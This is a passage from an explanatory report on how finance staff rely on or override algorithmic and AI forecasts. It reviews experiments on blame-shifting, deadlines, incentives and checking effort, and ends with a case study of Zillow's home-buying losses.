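Upward changes more than doubled the retailer's MAPE, from 32% to 65%, but its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand and calling that figure a forecast. A treasurer who enters low receipts to be safe creates the same confusion. Anyone who then adds a safety reserve allows for the same risk twice, and reviewers of forecast accuracy will mistake her deliberate caution for poor forecasting.

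Accuracy can also be the wrong test of an override. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. When merchants could override the forecasts that fed the stock-ordering algorithm, profits were 4.92% higher on average than when they could not. The same data showed that better accuracy need not bring higher profits. In cash management, an override that makes the forecast slightly less accurate could still be worthwhile if it prevents a breach of a loan agreement.

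Planners seem to improve forecasts most when they know something about the future that past data does not contain. *Predictably Unpredictable?* reports on Canyon Bicycles, which sells seasonal products that change quickly. Machine learning reduced forecast error by 24% compared with human judgement alone, and combining it with the experts' forecasts reduced error by a further 14%. If the 14% is relative to the machine-learning forecast, the total reduction was about 35%.

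*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment on about 1,888 retail products. Human changes helped AI forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. If this applies to cash, a finance team should spend less time second-guessing next week's erratic receipts and more on next quarter's forecast for a stable business unit. Many treasurers probably do the opposite because they have to act on next week's figure.

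### Overriding a model's view of customers

The field experiment closest to cash forecasting concerns suppliers that let their customers pay later. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends a credit limit. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The experiment covered 428 suppliers and close to 500,000 customers. A random half of the suppliers received an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit and were told to use their expertise and private information.

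The suppliers with the slider departed from the recommendations by 18% more than the control group did. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, moving credit towards customers whom the model rated as riskier without lending more in total. Their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers, which suggests that the suppliers had useful information that the model lacked.

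But the improvement in credit risk came only from customers that were private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For other customers, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. When suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more sales orders, so they may have been pursuing a different goal from the one the model was designed for. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), reports a similar overall result, with larger declines in credit risk and larger increases in sales orders for suppliers with the slider.

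Suppliers in the control group could also depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. It lasted only a few months. Credit2B did not save the slider settings, so the researchers inferred them from the credit that suppliers gave.

The result was different in consumer lending. CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* describes a randomised experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams on two million loan applications, in which loans approved by machine outperformed those approved by people in several critical respects. The two results are compatible because a supplier who has dealt with a small private firm for years may know that its owner always pays eventually, while a consumer loan officer probably knows little beyond the application form, which the machine can read as well.

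### Overrides of corporate cash forecasts

There is less evidence on cash forecasts, and most of it concerns forecasts that people made themselves rather than model forecasts they adjusted. Blanc and Setzer found that automatic correction can make local managers' good forecasts worse. Glaum and colleagues found that managers at Bayer forecast supplier payments better when they did their own calculations. Both results suggest that local finance staff often have useful information about cash.

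Managers do not always override a forecast to make it more accurate. Drawing on a corporation's cash forecasts, Knöll (2018) argues in *The Goal of Forecasting* that an organisational bias can replace accuracy as the aim of a revision, and that people conceal information in the process. A treasurer who sees that a subsidiary has cut its forecast by 0.5 million cannot tell from the number alone whether a customer is in trouble or a manager is deliberately forecasting low to leave a margin.

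### The accuracy of executives' own judgement

Executives who reject a model's forecast usually replace it with their own judgement, and CFOs are badly overconfident in theirs. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, analysed 14,800 CFO forecasts of the US stock market's return over the next year. The CFOs also gave ranges that were meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time. Only 31.5% of the ranges did, and the share was 24.0% for forecasts made since mid-2011.

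The CFOs' central forecasts were much better than their ranges. The average forecast and the average actual return were both about 5.0%. The ranges averaged 14.3 percentage points wide, but a range covering 80% of past annual returns would have been 40.6 points wide. After the actual return fell outside their range, CFOs widened the next one by only about 2 points, from 12.3. At that rate they would need around 14 misses to reach 40.6 points, but the researchers estimate that CFOs had stopped widening their ranges by the ninth miss. The CFOs who were most overconfident at the start learned the least from their misses.

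In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey found that executives who were overconfident about the stock market were similarly overconfident about their own firms' prospects. The problem therefore extends beyond market forecasts, which a CFO could reasonably say are not her job. The more overconfident CFOs also invested and borrowed more aggressively, according to Duke University's business school, whose researchers run the survey. This is a correlation, and it may arise because boards of ambitious companies prefer to hire confident CFOs.

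Overconfidence of this size could produce a lot of under-reliance without any dislike of algorithms. Take the executive from the earlier example, whose typical error is 0.6 million while the model's is 0.3 million. The best weight on the model is 0.8. If she believes that her own typical error is only 0.2 million, the same formula tells her to give the model a weight of 0.31:

0.2² / (0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.04 / 0.13 = 0.31

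Her combined forecast then has a typical error of about 0.43 million instead of 0.27 million. She used the right method and was open to the model's advice, but she lost almost half of its benefit because she does not know her own forecasting record.

### What finance leaders say about trust

Finance leaders say they are sceptical of AI. *CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 270 CFOs and other finance leaders at large US companies, all of whom used AI. Only 5% trusted it to produce board-ready financial reports without human review. They said their teams spent an average of 26% of the working day verifying or correcting AI output. The most common frustration, cited by 65%, was a confident answer based on the wrong data, and 56% said colleagues had received materially different answers from the same prompt and data.

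Datarails, which sells software to finance teams, commissioned the survey and has an interest in showing that AI needs better data behind it. The time spent checking is also the respondents' own estimate. More importantly, wanting a person to review a board report is not algorithm aversion, since most CFOs would presumably want a junior analyst's report reviewed too.

The survey does not show whether the checks work. A team can spend two hours a day confirming that the AI's totals add up and never ask whether a large customer will pay. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert had also insisted that they would not obey such an alert. A finance leader's stated distrust is therefore weak evidence that she will reject a bad forecast.

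An experiment on investment decisions suggests that distrust may keep people from consulting an algorithm more than it keeps them from using its advice. In FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions*, Gubini and Marsula describe participants who played a manager choosing between three options and could request an algorithm's advice at a small cost. Without an explanation of the algorithm, about 50% asked for advice on buying a machine and only about 20% on hiring an employee. Yet almost 80% of those who asked took the advice into account in some way. People who choose to pay for advice probably value it more than others do, so this share would be lower if everyone received the advice, as happens with a dashboard.

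### Why some people defer and others override

How much people defer to a system depends a good deal on whether they have seen it make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues varied this at random and found a clear effect. In Tse's share-price experiment, practice with feedback made students rely less on both the good algorithm and the poor one. The consultants who followed GPT-4 to the wrong brand had no feedback on its answer while they worked, whereas the retailer's planners could repeatedly compare forecasts with sales. But feedback does not always reduce deference. The Osaka students kept overpaying for advice after seeing what it had gained them.

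Expertise is a less reliable explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a forecasting formula and did worse as a result. But the consultants were also professionals, and many of them deferred. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed studies of AI that helps people analyse data. They found that researchers disagreed on whether experts show automation bias, even when the systems automated tasks to a similar degree. They also criticised the field for testing too few of the people who would use the systems.

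Some laboratory findings seem to carry over to experts. CFOs, like students, give ranges that are far too narrow. The retailer's staff reacted more strongly to poor AI forecasts in their daily work, as participants did in the laboratory. It is harder to say whether a CFO would move her own estimate halfway toward a poor cash forecast, as students do with share prices, because she knows her company and the students knew nothing about the shares.

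Payments as small as those in these experiments do not determine whether people rely on a model too much or too little. The Osaka students and Dietvorst's participants both earned more for accurate forecasts, but the students often relied too much and Dietvorst's participants too little. Dietvorst and colleagues also tried three payment rules with 206 people and found aversion to the model under all of them. People were least willing to use the model when the rule paid for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, apparently because the easier target made them more confident in themselves. The bonuses were at most $10, though, so we can infer little from these results about a CFO whose company could default on a loan. Larger stakes also bring fear of blame, which could make her rely on the model more or less.

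The role of the person reading the forecast may matter more. A demand planner makes forecasts for a living, sees the errors and can change the numbers. An executive further from the data often sees only a total and has no forecast of her own to defend. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to choose the model over a stranger's predictions than over their own. This tentatively suggests that people are more averse to an algorithm that might replace them, but the comparison was between separate experiments.

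People's roles cannot explain everything either. The executives in the Nvidia experiment had made their own forecasts before they raised them in response to ChatGPT, and the consultants had the contrary evidence in front of them. A proper test, which none of these experiments ran, would give planners and executives the same cash forecast, with the same record of errors, and vary whether they first had to make their own.

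An executive can also defer to a forecast that a planner has already overridden. Suppose the model forecasts 4.4 million, and a planner raises this to 5.0 million after an enthusiastic call from the sales team. The dashboard shows 5.0 million as the system's forecast. An executive who expected 4.0 million and gives the system's forecast a weight of 0.8 will settle on 4.8 million. With the model's own figure, she would have settled on 4.32 million. A colleague's optimism has therefore added 0.48 million to her forecast, though she believes she was relying on the model.

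## Conditions that make over-reliance more likely in finance

The same executive may question a model's forecast one month and accept it the next, depending on who will take the blame for a miss and how much work it would take to correct the forecast. Researchers have tested several such conditions in randomized experiments, but seldom with finance staff and hardly ever with cash forecasts. Most of these experiments measured only whether people relied more on advice, which is over-reliance only when they give the advice more weight than it deserves. For example, if the best weight to give a model is 0.8, a condition that raises the weight people give it from 0.4 to 0.5 improves their forecasts.

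### Someone else to blame

A manager who changes a forecast becomes responsible for the new number, but if she leaves it alone, she can blame whoever produced it. If a miss would hurt her more after she changed the forecast, keeping one she thinks is wrong may be safer for her, though not for the company.

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested this with 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, all of whom had a budget and at least one subordinate. Each played the head of a walking-aid manufacturer and had to set next year's production. An adviser, either a human marketing expert or an AI, supplied a sales forecast that the manager could change. Every manager received the same poor forecast, which the researchers had produced with simple exponential smoothing. This method averages past results, so it lags behind sales that grow by about 5% a year.

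The managers read that the board would question their competence if sales missed the forecast by more than 10%, and would want a written justification of at least 200 characters. For some managers, the board waived the justification if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, which in effect let them blame the adviser.

| Adviser | Could managers blame the adviser? | Managers | Average change to the forecast | Average final error |
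| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human expert | No | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human expert | Yes | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI | No | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI | Yes | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

Managers changed the human expert's forecast about half as much when they could blame the expert. Their final errors were 1.4 percentage points larger, although this difference could be due to chance. Being able to blame the AI did not make managers change its forecast less. The difference in the effect of blame-shifting between the human expert and the AI narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

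This experiment comes close to showing over-reliance directly, because the forecast was poor and the managers had reason to know it. The managers who made larger changes to it generally came closer to the actual sales, and expected their forecasts to be better. Those who left the expert's forecast alone were probably protecting themselves. That is a different problem from automation bias, and showing them the model's errors would not solve it.

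Aschauer and his co-authors think a scapegoat has to be convincing. After the task, managers rated how comfortable they felt dealing with the adviser, which the researchers used to measure its social competence. Among managers who could blame the AI, those who gave it low ratings changed its forecast by 6.85% on average, and those who gave it high ratings changed it by 4.48%. The published averages imply that only about 12 managers gave high ratings. Managers also chose their own ratings, so the difference may only show that people who like AI change its forecasts less. If the finding holds, a chatbot that can defend a forecast in conversation would be easier to blame than a number on a dashboard.

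Having to write a 200-character note is a mild penalty compared with a damaged career, but many companies create the same choice by requiring a written reason for every override and none for accepting the system's number. Aschauer and colleagues cite Fildes and Goodwin's finding that forecasters make fewer and smaller changes when they have to explain them in writing. Such a rule discourages pointless overrides, but it may also discourage a treasurer from changing the forecast after hearing that a customer is in trouble, if the treasurer cannot prove it.

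### Having to justify the number

A CFO may use a cash forecast to decide whether to buy a machine, or she may send it to a bank that will question it. When outsiders will examine the forecast, a source that looks objective becomes more attractive, even if it is no more accurate.

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) paid 410 online workers $1 each to value a house they imagined owning. Some were deciding whether to sell it (an operating decision), while others would state its value on a business loan application (a reporting decision). After making a first estimate, everyone saw a valuation from either an algorithm or an estate agent and then gave a final estimate.

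When people had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, they gave its valuation an average weight of 0.53 in the operating decision and 0.72 in the reporting decision. The algorithm's valuation was always 6% below the person's first estimate. At these weights, an owner who first estimated $300,000 would see a valuation of $282,000 and settle on about $290,500 when deciding whether to sell and about $287,000 on the loan application.

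The gap almost disappeared, with weights of 0.65 and 0.70, when people also read that 90% of the algorithm's valuations were within $5,000 of the sale price. The same information raised the weight on the estate agent's valuation in the reporting decision from 0.58 to 0.79. The accuracy figure therefore changed which valuation people trusted more for the loan application, from the algorithm's to the agent's.

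Aghazadeh and colleagues attribute the algorithm's initial advantage to its reputation for objectivity. In a follow-up with 101 people filling in the loan application, 54% of those who aimed for an objective estimate chose the algorithm as their adviser, compared with 37% of those who aimed for an accurate one. The researchers had not predicted the difference between 0.53 and 0.72. It also cannot count as over-reliance, because participants could not have known that the advice was calculated from their own first estimates and so contained no new information about the house.

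Auditors also have to defend their numbers, and experiments with them have mostly found the opposite. Aghazadeh and her co-authors reviewed this work and found that people preparing or checking financial reports generally give less weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human's, especially when an inspection is likely. The effect of having to justify a number may therefore depend on what the reviewer is likely to accept. A CFO has a reason to stay close to the model if her bank regards models as neutral, but a reason to move away from it if the bank will ask how it works and she cannot explain it.

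### Pay for accuracy

Paying people for accuracy could lead them to use the best information available, including a model's forecast, or to work harder on their own judgement and trust it more. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, a seminar abstract, cites experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which pay had the second effect and people lost much of the benefit of a good algorithm.

In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2024), Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues asked almost 1,500 people to estimate the nightly rates of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Two-thirds of them saw an algorithm's estimate before giving a final answer. Some earned a fixed amount, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament. Accuracy pay and the tournament both made people spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm. Accuracy pay raised the weight people gave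 the algorithm's estimate by 0.14 for the first apartment and by 0.09 for the last five.

In this task, the extra reliance on the algorithm was an improvement. When the researchers used both estimates to predict the true price, the algorithm's had a coefficient of about 0.85 and the participant's own had one of about 0.05. The participants' estimates added almost nothing to the algorithm's, so they should have followed it almost completely. Even so, the incentives did not clearly reduce their final errors, partly because people differed so much in their first estimates and in how far they adjusted them.

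Everyone in the Vienna experiment had a good algorithm, so the results do not show how incentives affect people with a poor one. An executive's bonus also rarely depends on forecast accuracy alone. It is more likely to depend on meeting a target, which gives her a reason to prefer some forecasts to others.

### The effort of correcting a figure

Accepting a forecast usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean calling a subsidiary, finding out which invoices are missing and working out a better number. A busy executive who is only slightly suspicious may decide the forecast is good enough.

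Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied this effort in an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* and cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some wrong. All participants had to say whether each figure was right, and about half also had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one.

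People who had to supply the correct value rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66%. In cash forecasting, querying a correct receipt wastes ten minutes of a treasurer's time, while accepting a customer payment that the model has counted twice could leave the company short of cash. A reviewer who accepts more wrong figures can therefore cost the company much more, even if their overall accuracy stays the same.

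The kind of error mattered far more than the effort of correcting it. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to detect. A comparable error in a cash forecast would be counting money that a subsidiary cannot legally transfer. The number would match the bank statement, so a reader who checked it only against that statement would approve it.

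A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best, or that the prize was too small. Among those who had answered a survey a week earlier, however, people with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and time spent. This is only a correlation, and fewer than half the participants had taken the survey, but it suggests that an enthusiast for the new forecasting system may not be the best person to review it.

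### Deadlines

Earlier studies disagree on whether time pressure increases reliance on the number already on the screen, though it should, because it leaves less attention for checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2008 study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and a 2022 study in which they relied less. In another experiment on predicting students' performance, people with less time found it harder to move away from an AI's prediction. A study of consumers' price judgements found no effect of time pressure on anchoring.

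Rosbach's team then ran an experiment with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They had a ten-second limit for half the images in each round. The researchers measured reliance with a version of the shift rate that always falls between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it.

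The experts may have been right to rely more on the AI when they were rushed. Without it, their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they had only ten seconds, while the AI was just as accurate as before. Suppose that the AI's typical error equals the experts' unhurried error and that the two sets of errors are unrelated. The best weight on the AI is then 0.50 without a time limit, and with one it becomes:

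15.3² / (15.3² + 13.6²) = 234 / 419 = 0.56

This is about the same as the increase the researchers measured. The calculation uses average errors instead of standard deviations, and the AI's true error may have been different, but it shows that relying more on the AI under pressure is not necessarily a bias.

Rosbach's team also counted the cases in which wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer about whether the tumour share was above 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements (7%) without a time limit and in the same number with one. The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure, at 28 percentage points compared with 19, but with so few cases the difference is uncertain. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. None of this evidence comes from finance, where people working to a deadline usually have hours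 rather than ten seconds.

### A model that is usually right

As a model improves, checking it is worthwhile less often. Dell'Acqua formalises this idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and concludes that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. In a simplified version of the argument, a correct decision is worth 1 to the person making it, and a careful check always finds the right answer but subtracts 0.2 from that value.

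| AI's accuracy | Value to her of accepting without a check | Value to her of checking | What she does | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.80 | Checks | 100% |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.80 | Accepts | 85% |

With the better AI, she stops checking and 15% of her decisions are wrong. This is a reasonable choice for her, because her net benefit rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The company loses only if a wrong decision harms it more than it harms her. That is likely in cash management, since a check takes an hour of her afternoon and a missed error could put the company in breach of a loan agreement.

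Dell'Acqua tested the theory on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and had to pick the candidates with good mathematical ability, which the researcher knew from their results in an international skills test. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew which accuracy to expect. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application, followed the recommendations more automatically and judged the candidates less accurately than those with the 75% AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

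The loss of accuracy is much less certain than the loss of effort. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters made the right choice 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two AIs was barely statistically significant, and only on a score that combined each choice with the recruiter's confidence in it. The instructions also described the better AI more favorably, so recruiters may have reacted to the wording.

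Collins also points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. Recruiters who used it were more than ten percentage points less accurate than that because they overrode it. They followed the AI too little even though they paid less attention, so the experiment is weak evidence for over-reliance. Without the AI, these recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time, whereas the theory assumed that a careful check always finds the right answer.

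Later evidence on track records is limited. Beck's team made the AI's first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. But three figures are a very short record compared with a year of good monthly forecasts. The same paper cites a 2021 experiment in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

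Executives are more likely to become complacent about an alert system that has correctly raised no alerts for two years than about cash forecasts, because the forecasts miss by some amount every month.

### Forecasts that agree with the plan

An executive who hopes to open a new warehouse will probably check a forecast that rules it out more carefully than one that allows it. She over-relies on the model when she accepts a favorable forecast without a check she would have made on an unfavorable one. The shift rate cannot detect this kind of over-reliance. If the model's forecast equals her own, the formula divides by the gap between them, which is zero.

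Uneven checking can bias the forecasts a company uses even when its model is unbiased. Suppose a company's plan assumes a realistic 4.0 million of cash each month, and the model's errors around that figure follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 million. The CFO investigates every forecast below the plan and corrects it to 4.0 million, but she accepts every forecast above it. About half the model's forecasts are too high, by an average of 0.24 million, and she leaves these uncorrected, so her forecasts for the whole year are 0.12 million too high on average. A review of her overrides would not reveal the bias, because every correction she made was right.

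None of the forecasting experiments described so far randomly assigned managers welcome or unwelcome forecasts of equal quality. The homeowners in Aghazadeh's study always received unwelcome advice, because the valuation was below their own and a higher one would have brought a better price or a larger loan. The researchers suggest testing welcome advice too. Aschauer's team cites a 2022 study of public-sector decisions, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which people used advice more when it confirmed their prejudices. The pathology experts were also reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted their first answers, whether or not the AI was right.

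Some of this reluctance is reasonable, because agreement between independent sources is evidence that a number is right. Agreement is much weaker evidence when someone has adjusted the model to match the budget.

The optimistic overrides in Fildes and Goodwin's data and the German subsidiaries' revisions towards a presumed target suggest that some people in companies want forecasts to suit a plan. People who change a forecast for this reason will presumably also leave one alone if it already suits the plan, but the records cannot confirm this because they contain only the changes people made.

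### A person's approval

A treasurer's signature can make a model's forecast more convincing because it suggests that someone with local knowledge has checked the number. The savings-bank study in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* is consistent with this, since customers followed the AI's advice more readily when a banker had the final say. But they were choosing investments, not reading forecasts, and following the advice more often does not mean they relied on it too much.

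In the Vienna experiment, Greiner and colleagues isolated the effect of the description by telling some participants that the algorithm's estimate also drew on five people who knew the city's property market. Among participants with fixed pay, this raised the weight they gave the advice by about 0.09 for the first apartment and 0.05 for the last five, although the estimates did not predict the true prices any better. The description made little difference among participants paid for accuracy, who had more to gain from judging the advice well.

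A CFO who would have questioned an AI's forecast may accept it once the treasurer has approved it, because the approval provides someone to blame. Aschauer's managers deferred more to an adviser if they could blame that adviser, but only when the adviser was human. Human involvement does not always make advice more persuasive, however. Without an accuracy figure, Aghazadeh's loan applicants gave more weight to the algorithm than to the estate agent. None of the experiments described here tested an AI forecast that a person had approved.

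A second reader can even reduce the number of errors that a company catches. Suppose a CFO working alone would notice 40% of serious errors in a forecast, and a treasurer who reviews it first notices 30%. If they work independently, together they catch 58%:

1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58

If the CFO relaxes because the treasurer has signed, and now notices only 10% of the errors that reach her, together they catch 37%:

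1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37

The company has added a check, yet it catches fewer errors than the CFO did alone. These percentages are invented, but the same thing happens whenever a signature makes the next person read less carefully and the signer's check doesn't make up for the errors that person then misses.

### How well the evidence applies to financial forecasting

The table ranks the conditions by how strongly the evidence links them to over-reliance on financial forecasts. Effects found among managers making forecasts rank above larger effects found in other fields.

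| Rank | Condition | Closest evidence | Result | Strength for financial forecasting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Someone to blame | 143 managers with a poor sales forecast (Aschauer and colleagues) | Managers changed a human expert's forecast half as much, but not an AI's | Moderate for human advisers, weak for AI |
| 2 | A person's approval | Bank customers, and people estimating apartment prices (Greiner and colleagues) | People followed AI advice more when humans were involved | Moderate for greater reliance, weak for over-reliance |
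| 3 | Having to justify the number | 410 online workers valuing a house (Aghazadeh and colleagues) | Weight on the algorithm was 0.72 instead of 0.53, but only without an accuracy figure | Weak, and studies of auditors point the other way |
| 4 | Agreement with the plan | Company records of changes to sales and cash forecasts | Forecasters leaned towards optimism and targets | Weak, because no experiment tested acceptance directly |
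| 5 | Effort of correcting | 2,784 people checking figures from company reports (Beck and colleagues) | People accepted more wrong figures, with no loss of overall accuracy | Weak |
| 6 | A good track record | 181 recruiters (Dell’Acqua) | Recruiters made less effort but still followed the better AI too little | Very weak |
| 7 | Deadlines | 28 pathology experts (Rosbach and colleagues) | Weight on the AI was 0.54 instead of 0.48, possibly for good reason | Very weak, with conflicting earlier results |
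| 8 | Pay for accuracy | People estimating apartment prices (Greiner and colleagues) | People relied more on an algorithm that deserved it | None for over-reliance |

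## How forecasts became company losses: Zillow and other cases

A participant who accepts a bad forecast in an experiment loses part of a bonus, but in a company other people act on the forecast before anyone knows it is bad, and the loss depends on how much they have committed by then. The best-documented example is Zillow, an American property website that bought thousands of homes for resale, using software to help set the prices it paid. In November 2021 it closed the home-buying business and estimated that the homes had lost up to $569 million in value. Zillow was forecasting house prices rather than cash balances, and people still disagree about whether the model or the managers caused the loss.

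### From forecast to commitment

Suppose a model forecasts in January that a company will have 5.0 million in cash at the end of June. The CFO puts the figure in the budget, and the board approves a new warehouse because of it. By March the company has signed a lease, hired twelve people and arranged a smaller credit line than it would otherwise have wanted. The model now forecasts 4.2 million. The board would have rejected the warehouse if it had seen that figure in January, but the company has now spent or promised most of the money.

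The forecast also loses its caveats. The treasurer who compiled it knew it could easily be wrong by half a million, but the budget has only the single figure, and the manager who hires the warehouse staff sees only an opening date. By then nobody thinks of 5.0 million as a forecast, so nobody checks it as one. If cash falls behind the budget, managers may blame the sales team for a shortfall that exists only because the January forecast was too high.

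A homeowner who accepted Zillow's final offer could choose a closing date up to 90 days away, according to Jaeger's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by investors suing the company. Zillow stopped signing new contracts in October 2021, but it still bought 8,594 homes in the last quarter of the year because it had already agreed to buy them. It expected to lose $240 million to $265 million on those homes, or about $30,000 each. Nearly half of the $569 million therefore came from homes that Zillow did not yet own at the end of September.

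### How Zillow set its prices

Zillow began publishing computer estimates of house prices, called Zestimates, in 2006. In April 2018 it started buying homes through a business called Zillow Offers, which paid cash, made light repairs and tried to resell quickly. It charged sellers a fee of 5% to 9% (Lambert, 2022, *Zillow’s $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster*). Zillow planned to make little on the homes themselves, and its CFO told investors that it aimed to keep the gain or loss within 2%. Its revenue averaged about $358,000 per home sold in early 2021, so 2% was about $7,200.

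Executives believed such a business needed to be very large to make money. Rich Barton, who became chief executive in February 2019, set a goal of buying 5,000 homes a month. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, later told Lambert that Zillow had to automate its transactions to cover the fixed costs.

At first, Zillow paid local estate agents to value each home and compared their figures with the algorithm's, and a team in Seattle then vetted the offers. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that, under Barton, Zillow minimised these checks to send offers faster and cut costs. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as its initial offer in some markets. An inspection still came before the final offer.

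Half of all Zestimates were within 2% of the sale price for homes already on the market, but the median error for other homes was 6.9%, or almost $25,000 on a $358,000 home. Zillow says most of the homes it bought were not yet listed. Its pricing staff and inspectors could correct some of that error, but the company also had to forecast how the price would change before it could resell the home, which an inspection could not determine.

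### Falling behind the plan

In early 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's models had forecast, so its offers were too low and many owners turned them down. Zillow earned 5.49% before interest on homes sold in the first quarter, well above its 2% limit. But it bought only 1,856 homes and fell behind its annual plan. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the investors quote, a senior vice-president called the situation "code red".

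Managers tracked their progress against the plan on a forecasting dashboard called Goals Pacing, which an unnamed former senior data scientist described to the investors' lawyers. His team updated it daily with the numbers of owners requesting offers, offers made and accepted, inspections, and purchases, and compared these with the goals. It also tracked forecast accuracy by day, week, month and quarter. Every Zillow Offers executive had access. About 50 people attended a monthly meeting to plan staffing and review the goals, and in the first half of 2021 they often discussed the missed purchase targets.

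The business measures that the data scientist listed were all about volume, though he did not say the list was complete. If the dashboard did not compare resale prices with purchase prices, it would have shown a business recovering through the summer while it was buying homes at a loss.

### Project Ketchup

Zillow responded by raising its offers. The investors allege that it used a programme called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with its larger rival, Opendoor. They say managers added fixed increases, called overlays, to the prices produced by the algorithm and the pricing analysts, without changing the algorithm itself.

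The former data scientist recalled a first overlay of about 4% around the end of May 2021, and a total of 7% to 8% on average by July. A former pricing analyst remembered similar additions starting in March, which appeared in his spreadsheet as a value he could not change. At first they were about $10,000 and affected one offer in ten, but by September they affected nine in ten. In one case he valued a home at $800,000 and the system added $75,000. When he and other analysts complained, he said, the machine-learning team insisted the system was working properly.

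Jaeger's complaint gives Zillow's purchases for each quarter:

| Quarter | Homes bought | Offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October to December 2020 | 1,789 | Before the purchase shortfall |
| January to March 2021 | 1,856 | Too low to attract enough sellers |
| April to June 2021 | 3,805 | Zillow raises them |
| July to September 2021 | 9,680 | Higher offers continue |
| October to December 2021 | 8,594 | New offers stop in October, but signed contracts still close |

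The data scientist said the team knew by August that it would reach its annual target. He did not think Zillow removed the overlays. Redfin, a competitor, had started making more cautious offers in March.

Higher offers attract more sellers, especially owners whose homes the company has overvalued. For example, suppose a company's valuations are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 5%. Suppose also that every owner knows what their home is worth and accepts any offer above that.

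| Added to every offer | Offers accepted | Average overpayment on homes bought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 4.0% |
| 4% | 79% | 5.8% |
| 7% | 92% | 7.8% |

With unbiased valuations and no addition, this company still overpays by an average of 4% on the homes it buys. Adding 7% nearly doubles both its purchases and its average overpayment, so its total loss is about 3.6 times as large. Real owners are less certain what their homes are worth, and many will take a lower price for a quick sale, so the effect at Zillow was probably weaker.

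Zillow's public evidence of accuracy could not have revealed this problem. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer said that when owners turned down Zillow's offer and sold to somebody else, the sale price was within 1% of that offer. That comparison left out every home that Zillow bought. A company can easily make the same mistake with a cash forecast if it tests the forecast's accuracy over all months but used it to decide on borrowing or investing in only a few.

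### The homes that did not sell

Zillow hired 2,500 people in the first nine months of 2021, increasing its workforce by 45%, but still could not repair and resell homes fast enough. The investors allege that Zillow worsened the delay by cutting contractors' pay, which led some to refuse its jobs. The median time between buying and selling a home rose from about 50 days for homes sold in March to 84 days for those sold in October. Employees told Business Insider that holding a home cost about $225 a day. At that rate, the extra 34 days cost $7,650, slightly more than the 2% margin on an average home.

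Lambert traces one such purchase, a house near Cincinnati that its owners had listed for $338,500. Zillow paid $350,000 and tried to sell it for $366,000. The house sold three months later for $329,000, a loss of $21,000. Holding costs of $225 a day would have added about $20,000 to that loss.

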